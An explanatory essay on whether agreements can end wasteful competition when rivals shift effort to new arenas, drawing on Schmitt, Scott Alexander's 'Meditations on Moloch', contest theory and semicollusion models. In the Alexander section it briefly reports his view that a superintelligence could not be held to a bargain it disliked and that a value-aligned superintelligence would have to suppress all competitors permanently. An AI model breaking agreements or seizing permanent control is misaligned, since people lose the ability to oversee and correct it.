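# Can coordination end wasteful competition if rivals keep finding new ways to compete?

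## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

Wasteful competition is rivalry in which the effort mostly changes who gets a prize and creates little of value. An arms race between two well-matched countries is the usual example, since both spend more and neither ends up safer. Because all the rivals could gain by spending less, people often propose a truce, meaning any agreement, law or norm that limits effort in one or more arenas. An arena is an activity in which rivals can spend effort to gain on one another, such as pricing, advertising or warship building. The displacement argument against truces is that rivals who can no longer compete in one arena will move their effort to another, so a truce changes the form of the waste but does little to reduce it.

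Writers in several fields have made versions of the argument. The economist George Stigler asked whether firms that agree on a price will compete away the profit by other means, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau complained that people had ended their private quarrels by forming states, which then fought wars with one another. Two other writers put the pessimistic view in general terms. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, in *The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations* (1929), described four centuries of European history as a search for neutral ground that repeatedly became a new area of conflict. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), described competitors who give up one good thing after another to gain an advantage, but end up level with each other and worse off.

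### Why rivals want a truce and are tempted to break it

Game theorists model the problem with the prisoners' dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. They wanted to know whether players would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners later, for an audience of psychologists.

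Suppose two rivals, A and B, want the same prize, and each can either hold back or compete. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A competes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers fit a simple example in which the prize is worth 6 and the rivals split it whenever they make equal efforts. A rival who competes alone spends 1 and takes the whole prize, for a net gain of 5. When both compete, each has to spend 2 to keep pace and gets half the prize, for a net gain of 1.

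If B holds back, A gets 5 by competing and 3 by holding back. If B competes, A gets 1 by competing and 0 by holding back. A does better by competing either way, and the same is true for B, so both compete and each gets 1. The economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, in *Prisoners' Dilemma*, give the same reasoning for two suspects under interrogation, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the four payoffs the temptation (here 5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0).

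Dividing the prize is zero-sum, since whatever A gains, B loses. The contest as a whole is negative-sum because the effort of competing reduces the rivals' combined payoff. That payoff is 6 when both hold back, 5 when one competes and 2 when both do. Economists use the term rent dissipation for the rivals' total spending as a share of the prize. When both compete (the bottom right cell), it is 4 out of 6, or two thirds.

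A truce would raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 3, so both want one. But each could get 5 by breaking it while the other kept it, and a promise alone doesn't change those payoffs. An economics textbook from Macmillan uses the Cold War as an example, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union spent vast sums for forty years without either gaining a decisive advantage, and that both would have been better off spending less. A page on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, gives a more everyday example. Scientists competing for a fixed pot of grant money all lose time writing applications, but the total they receive stays the same. If they promised to cap the hours, each would have a reason to exceed the cap.

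Competition that hurts the rivals sometimes benefits everyone else, though. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, part of a free online textbook, describes a market in which a small group of firms can keep prices high by acting as a cartel. When a third firm enters, there is less profit for each to share, and each firm now does better by cutting its price, so they all earn less than they would have by cooperating. The firms' payoffs have the same structure as those in the table above, but their customers pay less, and anyone who takes the customers into account may well prefer that outcome. Whether a contest is wasteful therefore depends on its total effect on everyone, because an agreement that helps the rivals can harm the public.

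### The premises, and how much they prove

The displacement argument grants that rivals may sign a truce and even keep it. It then needs four premises.

1. The prize remains. The truce limits effort, and winning is worth as much as before.
2. Another arena is open, in which effort can also help to win the prize.
3. Moving there pays: some extra effort in the new arena brings a rival more than it costs.
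4. No agreement covers the new arena in time. Rivals start spending there before anyone extends the truce.

If all four hold, rivals shift their effort to forms of competition the truce doesn't cover. This displacement differs from cheating because it breaks no promise. Inspectors and fines discourage rivals from breaking a truce, but they don't stop a rival from obeying every clause and spending the savings on competing elsewhere.

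Any of the premises can fail. If a city starts to award its taxi licences by lottery, effort no longer wins the prize, which removes most of the reason to lobby. Rivals may also gain nothing by moving their effort to another arena. Displacement requires arenas that are substitutes, where effort in one can replace effort in the other. Aircraft carriers and carrier aircraft are instead complements, because each makes the other more effective, so a navy that is barred from building carriers has less use for the aircraft.

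The premises also show that some effort will move, but not whether it will be nearly all of it or very little. The argument therefore has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, truces always fail completely. Using the numbers in the table, two rivals sign a truce to get 3 each and are sooner or later back at 1. In the weak form, truces often fail in part, which leaves each rival somewhere between 1 and 3. The strong form requires two large additional assumptions, that the new arena absorbs as much effort as the old one did and that a suitable arena is available after every truce.

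When coordination restricts one form of competition, rivals can shift their effort to another instrument, a later technology or a larger group. Schmitt described the shift to other instruments in *The Concept of the Political*, where he observed that powers that condemn war can still cut off credit, embargo raw materials and wreck currencies. He pointed to a 1921 League of Nations resolution that listed economic sanctions and cutting off a civilian population's food among the available means.

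In the version over time, an invention creates a new way to compete that nobody could have named when the agreement was signed. No naval treaty of the 1920s had a clause on nuclear missiles, for example. In the upward version, people stop fighting each other by forming groups, and the groups then fight each other. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that a state ends the war of each against all. But the political philosopher Leo Strauss, commenting on Schmitt, pointed out that in Hobbes's own doctrine the state of nature continues between nations.

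### Schmitt: neutral ground becomes the next battlefield

Schmitt gave his lecture in Barcelona in October 1929, four years before he joined the Nazi Party. It was about what he called the central domain, the field of thought that the leading thinkers of an age treat as decisive and through which they expect to solve all other problems. In Europe, he said, this was theology in the sixteenth century, metaphysics in the seventeenth, morality in the eighteenth and economics in the nineteenth, and a faith in technology was taking over in the twentieth.

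In his account, weariness of conflict drove these shifts. After the religious disputes and wars, Europeans looked for a subject they could agree on through discussion, and they built "natural" systems of law, morality and even theology that left out the contested doctrines. Doctrine became a private matter. But the old antagonisms returned in the new domain, because it was now the one that mattered. It became "immediately another arena of struggle", and the search for a neutral domain started again. Religious wars turned into national wars, which then turned into economic ones.

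One example is the legal maxim, adopted by rulers in the age of religious wars, that whoever governs a territory decides its religion. The same rule was later applied to nationality. Schmitt thought that by 1929 it had extended to economics. In his view, no state could have both capitalism and communism, and the Soviet Union had put the new rule into practice.

Schmitt argued that technology could intensify peace or war but could not determine which prevailed, because a tool that serves everyone also serves every side in a war. Technology had looked like the safest refuge from conflict yet, since a radio or a postal service works the same way for everyone. He thought the series of refuges had ended with technology, and that the open question was which kind of politics would be strong enough to master it.

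Schmitt denied that he was offering a law of history. He limited his account to four centuries of European elites and said he could not speak for the Chinese, the Indians or the Egyptians. These disclaimers count against the reading in Juan Carlos Donado's *Schmitt's Spirit of Technicity*, which gives the sequence a strong sense of purpose, as if it had been heading for perfect neutrality all along.

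The lecture is a sketch and leaves gaps as evidence for the strong form. Schmitt doesn't measure the harm done by the successive struggles, so readers can't tell from it whether the economic conflicts were as harmful as the religious wars. By his own account, one neutralization also largely worked, since theology stopped being the main thing Europeans fought over. His account matches the displacement argument only loosely, because the object of the struggle changes along with the arena. The division of people into friends and enemies, which he considered the core of politics, stays constant and forms around whatever an age cares about most. That amounts to a bold version of the premise that the prize remains, in which people who lose interest in one prize will find another worth fighting over.

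### Alexander: the sacrifices never run out

Alexander posted his essay on 30 July 2014. Moloch was an ancient god of child sacrifice. Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses the name for whatever makes a civilization consume its own people, and Alexander uses it for bad incentives that nobody chose. He goes through fourteen cases, including arms races, bidding for houses near good schools, local governments that cut taxes to attract business, and scientists who keep using weak statistics because careful methods make for duller papers.

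He finds one pattern in them. During a competition for some X, competitors get a chance to give up another value for more X. Those who take it prosper and the rest die out. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, and the value is gone. His plainest example is an island full of rats. Once the island can feed no more rats, a sect that gives up art to spend longer looking for food loses fewer of its young, and some generations later no rat makes art.

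Cooperation is harder on the island than in the table of payoffs, where two players who can both see the 3 and the 1 might still reach an agreement. Rats who agree to keep their art are still subject to selection, and any sect that never agreed will displace them. Protecting one value also leaves all the others available for sacrifice, and Alexander expects competition to keep moving to new values until human ingenuity can find no way to make things worse.

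Yet people still have art, and he lists four things that hold the process back. Resources may be plentiful, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the animals there can eat for a while without competing. Physical limits help, since a slave owner who denies slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them. Competitors also often gain by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation, for example, has to please customers and attract pickers. Finally, people coordinate through governments, professional codes, friendships and anything else that backs a rule with a penalty.

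Alexander trusts only coordination in the long run, because he expects technology to weaken the other restraints. Stimulants and tracking devices would loosen the physical limits on forced labour, and robots don't need sleep. Software minds that copy themselves could use up any surplus as fast as hardware allowed. With a mechanical coffee picker, a plantation no longer has to offer wages that people will accept, and people without wages soon stop being customers. He thinks technology could both help and hinder coordination. The internet helps people find each other and organize, but untraceable markets let some trades escape enforcement, and nobody could hold a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) to a bargain it disliked.

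He thinks retreat fails too. A community that bans the destructive practices internally still has neighbours who allow them. It can lose to those neighbours, copy them, or spend more and more of its wealth on defence. He sees only one way out, a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all its competitors permanently.

The argument depends most on its forecast about technology, which has the least support. New tools obviously create new ways to compete, but Alexander needs them to do so faster than they create ways to agree. He supports this with a handful of vivid examples, several of them about machines that did not exist when he wrote.

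### Two replies

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, posted on the blog Nintil around the end of 2015, answers Alexander case by case. Its main complaint is that he seems to assume people are entirely selfish, when assuming they are 95 percent selfish would already change the results. Actual prisoners often cooperate when they play the prisoners' dilemma in an experiment. Most everyday dealings are repeated, which gives people a reason to keep their word.

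Nintil's reply is most concrete when it discusses Alexander's story of a polluted lake. A thousand fish farms each earn $1,000 a month before pollution, and each farm's waste costs every farm $1, so profits are zero. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, every farm earns $700. An owner who switches the filter off earns $999 while the rest drop to $699, so others follow and profits fall back to zero. Nintil proposes a court-enforced contract that binds nobody until all thousand owners have signed it. Signing then offers each owner $700 instead of nothing, and an owner who later switches the filter off faces a fine instead of earning $999. One stubborn owner could still demand payment for a signature, and Nintil leaves that problem to the courts and to rules about who owns the lake.

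The contract deals well with cheating but doesn't address displacement, since the farmers could carry on their rivalry in any activity it does not mention. It also relies on a court with authority over the parties, and rival states have none. Nintil's argument about states draws on the record. Canada and Mexico could not stop the American army, yet the United States does not invade them. Nuclear stockpiles had also shrunk, and American military spending had fallen as a share of the economy. The evidence on spending is weaker now, because European governments have raised their defence budgets sharply since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

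Nintil's evidence on regulation bears more directly on displacement. If governments competed for investment by cutting whatever rules they were free to cut, they should have weakened pollution controls. The studies it cites found no such competition over air pollution or environmental certification, though another found some sign of it in employment protection. Governments therefore did not reliably compete in this way, even where they were free to and stood to gain investment.

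Zvi Mowshowitz challenges the logic of the argument in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019). People who despair, he says, reason that competitors must make any sacrifice that strengthens them, or someone else will make it and win. This holds under perfect competition, the textbook market with many sellers of identical goods, free entry and full information, where the price falls to the cost of making one more unit and no seller has anything to spare. He argues that real competition is less intense. Kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break, most employers pay more than the legal minimum, and scientists have begun to challenge the poor statistics in their fields. In the next post in the series, *Perfect Competition*, he reasons that perfect competition would destroy all value, and that since value remains, competition must be imperfect. Where people do give up everything for an edge, Mowshowitz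 suspects that the sacrifice rarely makes them more efficient and mostly shows others that they have made it, though he says he has yet to justify this.

Both replies work against the view that competition has already consumed everything or is about to. Alexander believes neither, which is why he lists restraints. He and his critics disagree about whether those restraints will last, and the critics partly concede this point. Nintil sets aside software minds and a hostile superintelligence as problems nobody yet knows how to solve. Mowshowitz says that holding out one day at a time will not be enough against an AGI, an artificial intelligence with general abilities at or above the human level.

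The survival of good things is as consistent with truces working as it is with truces achieving little in a rich world where nobody has yet had to give up very much. We can tell these apart only by looking at particular truces and finding out what the rivals did with the effort they saved.

### What would refute each form

The strong form is a universal claim, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. The exception would be a truce after which the rivals' total effort, across every arena and not only the one they had limited, stayed well below its old level for a long time. Someone who holds the strong form ought to say in advance how soon displacement should be complete, whether in five years or in fifty. Otherwise they can always answer that the contest will resume some day, and no evidence could refute the claim.

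The weak form is harder to refute because it is qualified by "often" and "in part", so a few successful truces would not disprove it. Refuting it would take a sample of truces, chosen without regard to how they turned out, most of which caused little or no extra effort elsewhere. Causation would be hard to establish. If two navies agree to limit battleships and then build more submarines, only the submarines they would not have built without the agreement count as displacement. To estimate that number, researchers would need to compare what the navies built with what similar rivals built without a truce, or with the navies' own building plans from before the agreement. The strongest evidence against the weak form would be that effort in neighbouring arenas usually falls after a truce, since that would mean the arenas were mostly complements and the argument was wrong about the direction of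 the effect.

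## How much of a truce's gain is lost when effort moves elsewhere?

The payoff table in the last section gives each rival two choices, to hold back or to compete. Estimating how much effort will move requires a model in which rivals can spend any amount. Economists most often use one that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. A simple measure of displacement is the extra spending in the open arenas as a share of the spending the truce stopped. The truce keeps its whole gain at 0 percent and none of it at 100 percent.

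### The Tullock contest

Suppose A spends a and B spends b to win a prize worth V, and neither gets the money back. A wins with probability

aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ)

and B wins otherwise. The number r measures how strongly effort decides the outcome. A higher r means less luck, as Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, explain. At r = 0 the winner is random whatever anyone spends. At r = 1 the contest is a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket, so a rival who spends twice as much as the other wins two times out of three. At r = 2 the same rival wins four times out of five. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the bigger spender always wins and the loser pays too.

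Each rival keeps spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings. If A's chance of winning is p, one more dollar raises it by about r × p × (1 − p) / a. Between equal rivals p is one half, so the dollar adds r/(4a) to A's chance and is worth rV/(4a). A stops when that equals 1, at a = rV/4. B does the same, so they spend rV/2 together, and rent dissipation is r/2. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, each spends 25 and wins half the time, for an average net gain of 25. A truce that ended all spending would double that to 50.

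The formula works up to r = 2, where the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. Above that, they have no single best amount to spend and have to randomize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that even then their total spending does not exceed the prize on average, although earlier writers had suspected it might.

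In this model, the share r/2 does not depend on the size of the prize, so doubling the prize doubles the spending. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest with many entrants in which cost rises with the square of effort. In that contest, the share grows in proportion to the prize and can exceed 1, so a truce that makes the prize bigger also raises the share spent competing for it.

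### Arenas that replace each other

Suppose two firms compete for customers by advertising, with r = 1, and the government bans the advertisements. The firms send out salespeople instead. If sales visits also have r = 1, the firms spend 50 on visits, the same as they spent on advertising, so the ban saves nothing.

This stays true if visits cost three times as much for the same influence. The higher price cuts the influence each firm gets from its budget by the same proportion, so the reductions cancel in the formula. Making an arena more expensive for everyone therefore doesn't make rivals spend less in it.

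A truce helps if each extra unit of influence costs more than the one before. If doubling a firm's influence takes four times the money, for example, influence grows with the square root of spending. This halves r when we measure effort in dollars, and total spending falls from 50 to 25.

So the saving depends on the new arena's r. If the rivals move from an arena with r = 1 to one with r = 0.5, they spend 25, half as much as before. If the new arena has r = 1.5, they spend 75, and the ban has made things worse. They may have ignored that arena before because it cost too much per unit of influence, but once both are in it, the unit cost no longer limits their spending.

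Rivals often compete in two arenas at once, and the effect of a truce then depends on which arena it closes. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total influence. In the first arena, a dollar always buys one unit of influence. In the second, s dollars buy 6√s units, so the first few dollars buy more influence than they would in the first arena, but returns diminish. Each rival spends 7 in the first arena and 9 in the second, for a combined total of 32. Banning the first arena cuts the total to 25. Banning the second raises it to 50, because the rivals lose the cheaper influence and have to buy all of it at a dollar per unit. In this example, a truce should cover the first arena, where returns don't diminish, even though the rivals spend less there.

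### Arenas that work together

In *Multi-activity contests* (2010), Emory University economists Maria Arbatskaya and Hugo Mialon studied the opposite case. Their examples include firms that seek government money through both efficiency and lobbying, and researchers who improve a paper's exposition as well as its content. In their model, each arena has a weight that measures its influence on the outcome. A rival's overall influence is the product of their efforts in all the arenas, each raised to the power of its arena's weight. As before, A's chance of winning is A's share of the total influence. Because the efforts multiply, more effort in one arena makes effort in the others more useful, and a rival who makes no effort in one arena has no influence.

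Rent dissipation in this model is

2αΘ / (1 + Θ)²

where α is the sum of the weights and does the job of r. Θ (capital theta) measures how lopsided the contest is. To find it, take the ratio of A's unit cost to B's in each arena, raise it to the power of that arena's weight, and multiply the results together. If Θ is 1 the rivals are equally strong overall, and if it is 9 the odds are nine to one in B's favour. With equal rivals the formula reduces to α/2, which is Tullock's result again.

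Suppose two equal rivals compete in two arenas that each have a weight of 0.5. Then α is 1 and dissipation is 0.50. With a prize of 100, each rival spends 12.5 in each arena. A ban on one arena lowers α to 0.5 and dissipation to 0.25. Each rival still spends 12.5 in the other arena, so no effort moves there, and the average net gain rises from 25 to 37.5. Each additional arena of this kind uses up another 25, so four would use up the whole prize.

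One of the model's axioms keeps effort from moving to the other arena. If both rivals multiply their effort in one arena by the same number, their chances do not change, so only the ratio of their efforts in each arena matters. Arbatskaya and Mialon treat a ban as a very low cap that applies to both rivals. Under the cap the ratio is one to one, so the capped arena no longer affects who wins, and the other arena becomes no more decisive. When two arenas are substitutes, the same ban does make the other one more decisive, because a given lead there becomes a larger part of the rivals' total influence. The finding that effort does not move therefore depends on an assumption about how arenas combine, which has to be checked for each pair of real arenas.

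*Contests with multi-tasking* (Clark and Konrad, 2005) offers a case in between, where each arena is a separate lottery and a rival must win a certain number of them to get the prize. When the prize goes to whoever wins two out of three, equal rivals each spend 12.5 per arena, for a total of 75. Suppose a truce closes two of the arenas and the third decides the prize alone. The truce eliminates the 50 spent in the closed arenas, but each rival now spends 25 in the third, which raises total spending there by 25 and offsets half the saving.

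With equal rivals and a prize of 100, the three cases compare as follows.

| How the arenas combine | Total before | Total after | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replaces the other, both with r = 1 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Best of three, with a ban on two | 75 | 50 | 50% |
| Two arenas multiply, with a ban on one | 50 | 25 | 0% |

The strong form of the displacement argument needs every truce to resemble the first row or do worse. The weak form fits the second.

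### When a ban evens up a lopsided contest

The rivals are equal in all three cases. If one is far ahead, both spend little, because the underdog is unlikely to win and the favourite doesn't need much effort to stay ahead. A ban that removes the favourite's advantage can lead both to compete hard in the arena that remains.

Suppose again that two arenas each have a weight of 0.5 and their effects multiply. The rivals are equal in the open arena, but A's unit cost is 81 times B's in the arena the truce closes. Θ is then √81 = 9, dissipation is 0.18, and A wins one time in ten. After the ban, the rivals are equal and dissipation is 0.25. Spending in the open arena rises from 0.09 to 0.25 of the prize, an increase of 0.16, which is more than the 0.09 the ban saved. The next table gives the result for other cost ratios.

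| A's unit cost relative to B's in the closed arena | Total before | Part spent in the closed arena | Total after | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| 4 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 25 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 32 | 16 | 25 | 56% |
| 34 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 100% |
| 81 | 18 | 9 | 25 | 178% |

The ban breaks even at a ratio of about 34. Gaps that wide are probably rare among rivals who take each other seriously, but moderate gaps are common, and for those the model gives the partial displacement that the weak form describes.

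With these weights, B, the favourite, loses from the ban once the cost ratio passes about 2.5. At a ratio of 81, for example, B nets 81 on average without the ban and 37.5 with it. Between 2.5 and 34, the ban still reduces waste, but A would have to compensate B for accepting it, or somebody else would have to impose it. Beyond 34, the ban lowers the rivals' combined payoff, so no side payment can make both better off. The combined payoff is the prize minus what the rivals spend, so if the prize is fixed and both correctly expect to gain from a truce, the truce cannot raise their total spending. Harmful bans in this model therefore come from outsiders or from rivals who misjudge their own strength.

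Sometimes displacement is welcome. Arbatskaya and Mialon mention employees who can win promotion by working hard or by flattering the boss. If the best workers are also the best flatterers, flattery makes the contest more lopsided, so banning it increases the total effort put into work. If the weaker workers are the better flatterers, flattery keeps the contest close, and the ban makes everyone work less. Rent dissipation counts all effort as a loss to the rivals, so an employer can't use it to judge which outcome is better.

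### Whether rivals keep the ban

Even two equal rivals who both gain from a ban may not keep it. Arbatskaya and Mialon work out when a rival does better by exceeding the cap while the other obeys it. In the example with two equal rivals and weights of 0.5, this happens whenever effort at the cap costs less than 12.5, which is what each rival would spend in the arena without a truce. Each rival therefore gains by breaking any cap that would reduce its spending there, as long as the other obeys.

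Rivals have the most to gain from cheating when caps are strict. Suppose the cap allows spending of 1 in the closed arena. If A secretly spends 4, A's overall influence doubles and its chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds. A spends an extra 3 and raises its expected winnings by almost 17. The temptation also grows with the value of the prize, the weight of the closed arena, and how evenly matched the rivals are elsewhere. A truce between close rivals over something important can therefore save a great deal, but it also needs the most careful inspection.

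*Dynamic Multiactivity Contests* (2010), a companion paper by the same economists, finds another benefit of rivals being able to watch each other. In its model, rivals who see each other's long-term investments before choosing their short-term efforts always spend less in total than if they had to choose everything at once.

### Caps that raise spending

Many truces limit a kind of spending without banning it. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed that such a limit can increase total spending. They modelled lobbying as an all-pay auction, where the politician gives the prize to the lobbyist who spends more.

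Suppose the prize is worth 180 to one lobbyist and 60 to the other. The weaker lobbyist will never spend more than 60, so the stronger one doesn't need to either. Without a cap, the stronger lobbyist picks an amount at random between 0 and 60 and spends 30 on average. The weaker one stays out two thirds of the time and averages 10, so the expected total is 40. With a cap of 29, both spend the maximum and the total rises to 58. The weaker lobbyist no longer stays out, because spending 29 guarantees at least a tie, and an even chance of winning is worth 30.

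With these values, any cap between 20 and 30 raises the total, a cap below 20 lowers it, and a cap above 30 has no effect. The range of caps that raise the total shrinks as the rivals become more alike and disappears when they are equal. As in Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, spending rises because the cap makes an uneven contest closer.

A cap can also draw in newcomers. Without one, only the two lobbyists who value the prize most spend anything. With a cap of 15, those two would spend 30 in total, but a third lobbyist who values the prize at 54 would now join them and raise the total to 45, more than the original 40. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* provides some field evidence for this kind of displacement. It examines laws in American states that limited contributions by political action committees, which collect and hand out campaign money. The laws generally increased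 the number of new committees, although very strict limits reduced it.

Campaign contributions are partly transfers to politicians, so a higher total does not always mean more waste. Che and Gale also consider the case in which part of each dollar is lost, and in that case the same caps increase waste. They note that spending on American congressional races had doubled since Congress limited contributions in the 1970s, but they caution that other things had changed too and that donors could get around the limits by giving to parties.

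Other economists have found that Che and Gale's result, that a cap can raise spending, depends on their assumptions. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that it does not hold in Tullock's lottery, where the bigger spender can still lose. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, argued that caps do not raise spending if lobbyists can exceed them at a price. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending once it is known how much each lobbyist wants the prize, but always reduces the expected total before then. A legislature that writes one rule for many future contests usually doesn't know how much each lobbyist will want the prize, so the case for caps is stronger than Che and Gale's example suggests.

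### Contests in the laboratory

*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested Che and Gale's result with the same two values, 180 and 60. The researchers recruited 240 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. Each person played 40 rounds of one version of the contest against changing opponents, half as the stronger side and half as the weaker. One version had a cap of 200, too high to matter, and others had caps of 53 or 29. The researchers paid participants for four of the rounds. They based their main comparisons on the second half of the rounds in each role, when people had had time to learn.

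| Cap | Stronger side's average bid | Weaker side's average bid | Average total | Total in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33.3 | 12.4 | 45.7 | 40 |
| 53 | 35.2 | 17.5 | 52.8 | 40 |
| 29 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 58 |

Weaker players bid more under the strict cap, as Che and Gale expected, but stronger players bid less by about the same amount. None of the differences in total bids was statistically significant. Part of the reason is that weaker players bid nothing in 22 percent of rounds under the strict cap, when in theory they should always have bid 29. The researchers also tested a cap of 53 that gave the weaker side a five-in-six chance of winning ties. In theory, this should have raised total bids to 80, but they came to 52.

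Under a strict cap, the favourite's effort fell, the underdog's rose, and the total stayed the same, so the experiment showed neither the expected harm nor any saving. Each version had only six separate groups of players, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but there was no sign of the large predicted jump from 40 to 58.

Experiments support the theory's more basic claim that people spend more when effort counts for more. Chowdhury and colleagues credit Millner and Pratt with the first laboratory test of a Tullock contest, in 1989. At r = 1, where theory predicts spending of 50 percent of the prize, their subjects spent 56 percent. At r = 3 they spent 84 percent. If a truce pushes rivals into an arena where effort is more decisive, they will probably spend more there. In later experiments with lotteries, people have regularly spent more than the equilibrium amount,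 which researchers have attributed to mistakes, impulsiveness and enjoyment of winning. People who enjoy winning may be harder to satisfy with a truce, because getting half of the prize without a fight doesn't replace that pleasure.

The most direct test of the displacement argument would let people compete in two arenas, close one, and record what they do in the other. Chowdhury and colleagues describe many experiments in which people divide their resources among several battlefields, but none that does this. A laboratory could run the test cheaply, in one version where the effects of effort in the two arenas add and another where they multiply.

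### What the models leave out

All of these models have a fixed list of arenas. In them, a ban can move effort to another arena on the list but cannot lead anyone to invent a new one, so they don't cover the case where technology keeps creating new contests. They also treat each contest as a single event, whereas real rivals meet again and can punish a partner who uses a truce as an excuse to start an arms race in another arena.

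The mathematical form of the contest also matters. In Tullock's formula, extra effort by whoever is ahead always makes the other side's next dollar less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that this is a property of the formula and need not hold in every contest. For example, when a leading firm's research leaks out through imitation or departing staff, it can make a follower's research more productive. They built a contest model in which the effect can go either way, and found that several familiar conclusions of contest theory depend on its direction. Low spending in lopsided contests may be one of them, since it depends partly on the underdog cutting its spending as the favourite spends more.

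The models also leave out the time rivals need to move their effort to other arenas. They compare spending before a truce with spending after the rivals have fully adjusted. A navy that gives up battleships, for example, needs years to design submarines and train crews for them. Even if the rivals eventually spend as much as before, they keep what they save in the meantime.

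## Can a partial truce leave the rivals worse off than none?

In most of the last section's examples, the prize stayed the same size when rivals limited their spending. But sellers who agree to stop cutting prices make the prize bigger, because every sale then earns more. If they can still win sales by advertising, building factories or adding services, they have more reason to do so than before. In 1968, Stigler asked whether they would compete away the whole gain.

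Economists call the arrangement semicollusion when firms agree on one matter and compete on others. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, explained why the agreement usually covers price. A firm can change its price quickly if the agreement breaks down. Investment takes much longer, and rivals notice it only after a delay, so a firm that kept a promise to limit investment could be left too small to defend its market. Firms therefore tend to agree on decisions they can easily reverse and keep competing in slow, expensive activities.

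### Half the extra margin goes on advertising

Steen and Sørgard (2010), in *Semicollusion*, a survey of the subject, begin with a model by the economist Richard Schmalensee. N firms all sell at a price P, each unit costs C to make, and customers buy S units in total. Firm i spends Aᵢ on advertising, and its profit is

(P − C) × S × Aᵢᵉ / (sum of every firm's Aᵉ) − Aᵢ − σ

where σ is the fixed cost of entering the market and e measures how strongly advertising moves sales. This is Tullock's contest again, with a prize of (P − C) × S and with e in place of r. The best amount for each firm to spend is

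A = (1/N − 1/N²) × e × (P − C) × S

With two firms and e = 1, each spends a quarter of the prize. Suppose they sell 1,000 units a year between them at a margin of $2. The prize is $2,000, so each firm spends $500 on advertising and has $500 left before the entry cost. If they agree to raise the margin to $4 and customers buy as much as before, each spends $1,000 and has $1,000 left. Customers pay $2,000 more in total, of which half goes into advertising and the firms keep the other half.

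When more firms compete, they keep a smaller share of the prize. Five firms spend 80 percent of it when e = 1 and all of it when e = 1.25. But the agreement leaves none of them worse off. As in Tullock's contest, they spend a fixed share of the prize, so a bigger prize leaves them with more, unless they spend all of it, in which case they keep nothing with or without the agreement.

### How a price agreement can make both firms poorer

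In *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, Fershtman and Gandal (1994) found a case where a partial truce leaves both firms worse off than no truce. Two firms first build capacity and then set a price. Suppose 1,000 people would take the product if it were free, and each $1 increase in the price drives away ten of them. A unit of capacity costs $10, and using it costs nothing more.

If the firms compete throughout, each builds enough capacity to make 300 units and sells them all at $40. Each takes in $12,000 and spends $3,000 on capacity, leaving a profit of $9,000. Neither builds more, because extra output would lower the price of everything it sells.

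Now suppose that both firms expect to agree on a price after they have built their capacity. Since the capacity is already paid for, they make the most money by charging $50, at which they sell 500 units for $25,000. They divide the sales in proportion to capacity. If each had still built 300 units, each would make $9,500, $500 more than by competing.

But one firm could build 600 units instead. It would get two thirds of the sales and make $10,667, while its rival's profit would fall to $5,333. Extra capacity no longer lowers the price, so the firms have lost their main reason for restraint. They will both be content with their plans only if each builds 625 units, because one more unit would then bring in just the $10 it costs. The firms then have 1,250 units of capacity to serve 500 sales, and each makes $6,250.

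The agreement adds $500 to each firm's revenue and $3,250 to its costs. If we count the $500 as what the truce saved, displacement is 650 percent. The table adds a third case, in which the firms also agree on capacity. The buyers' gain is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Price | Capacity per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $40 | 300 | $9,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 |
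| Agreement on price only | $50 | 625 | $6,250 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| Agreement on price and capacity | $55 | 225 | $10,125 | $10,125 | $30,375 |

Agreeing only on price gives the lowest total. Buyers still do better under it than under a full cartel, which charges them more.

The firms make an agreement that costs them money overall because they set the price after the factories are built, when both earn more by fixing the price than by fighting over it. A promise to compete on price later would prevent the building race, but neither firm would believe it.

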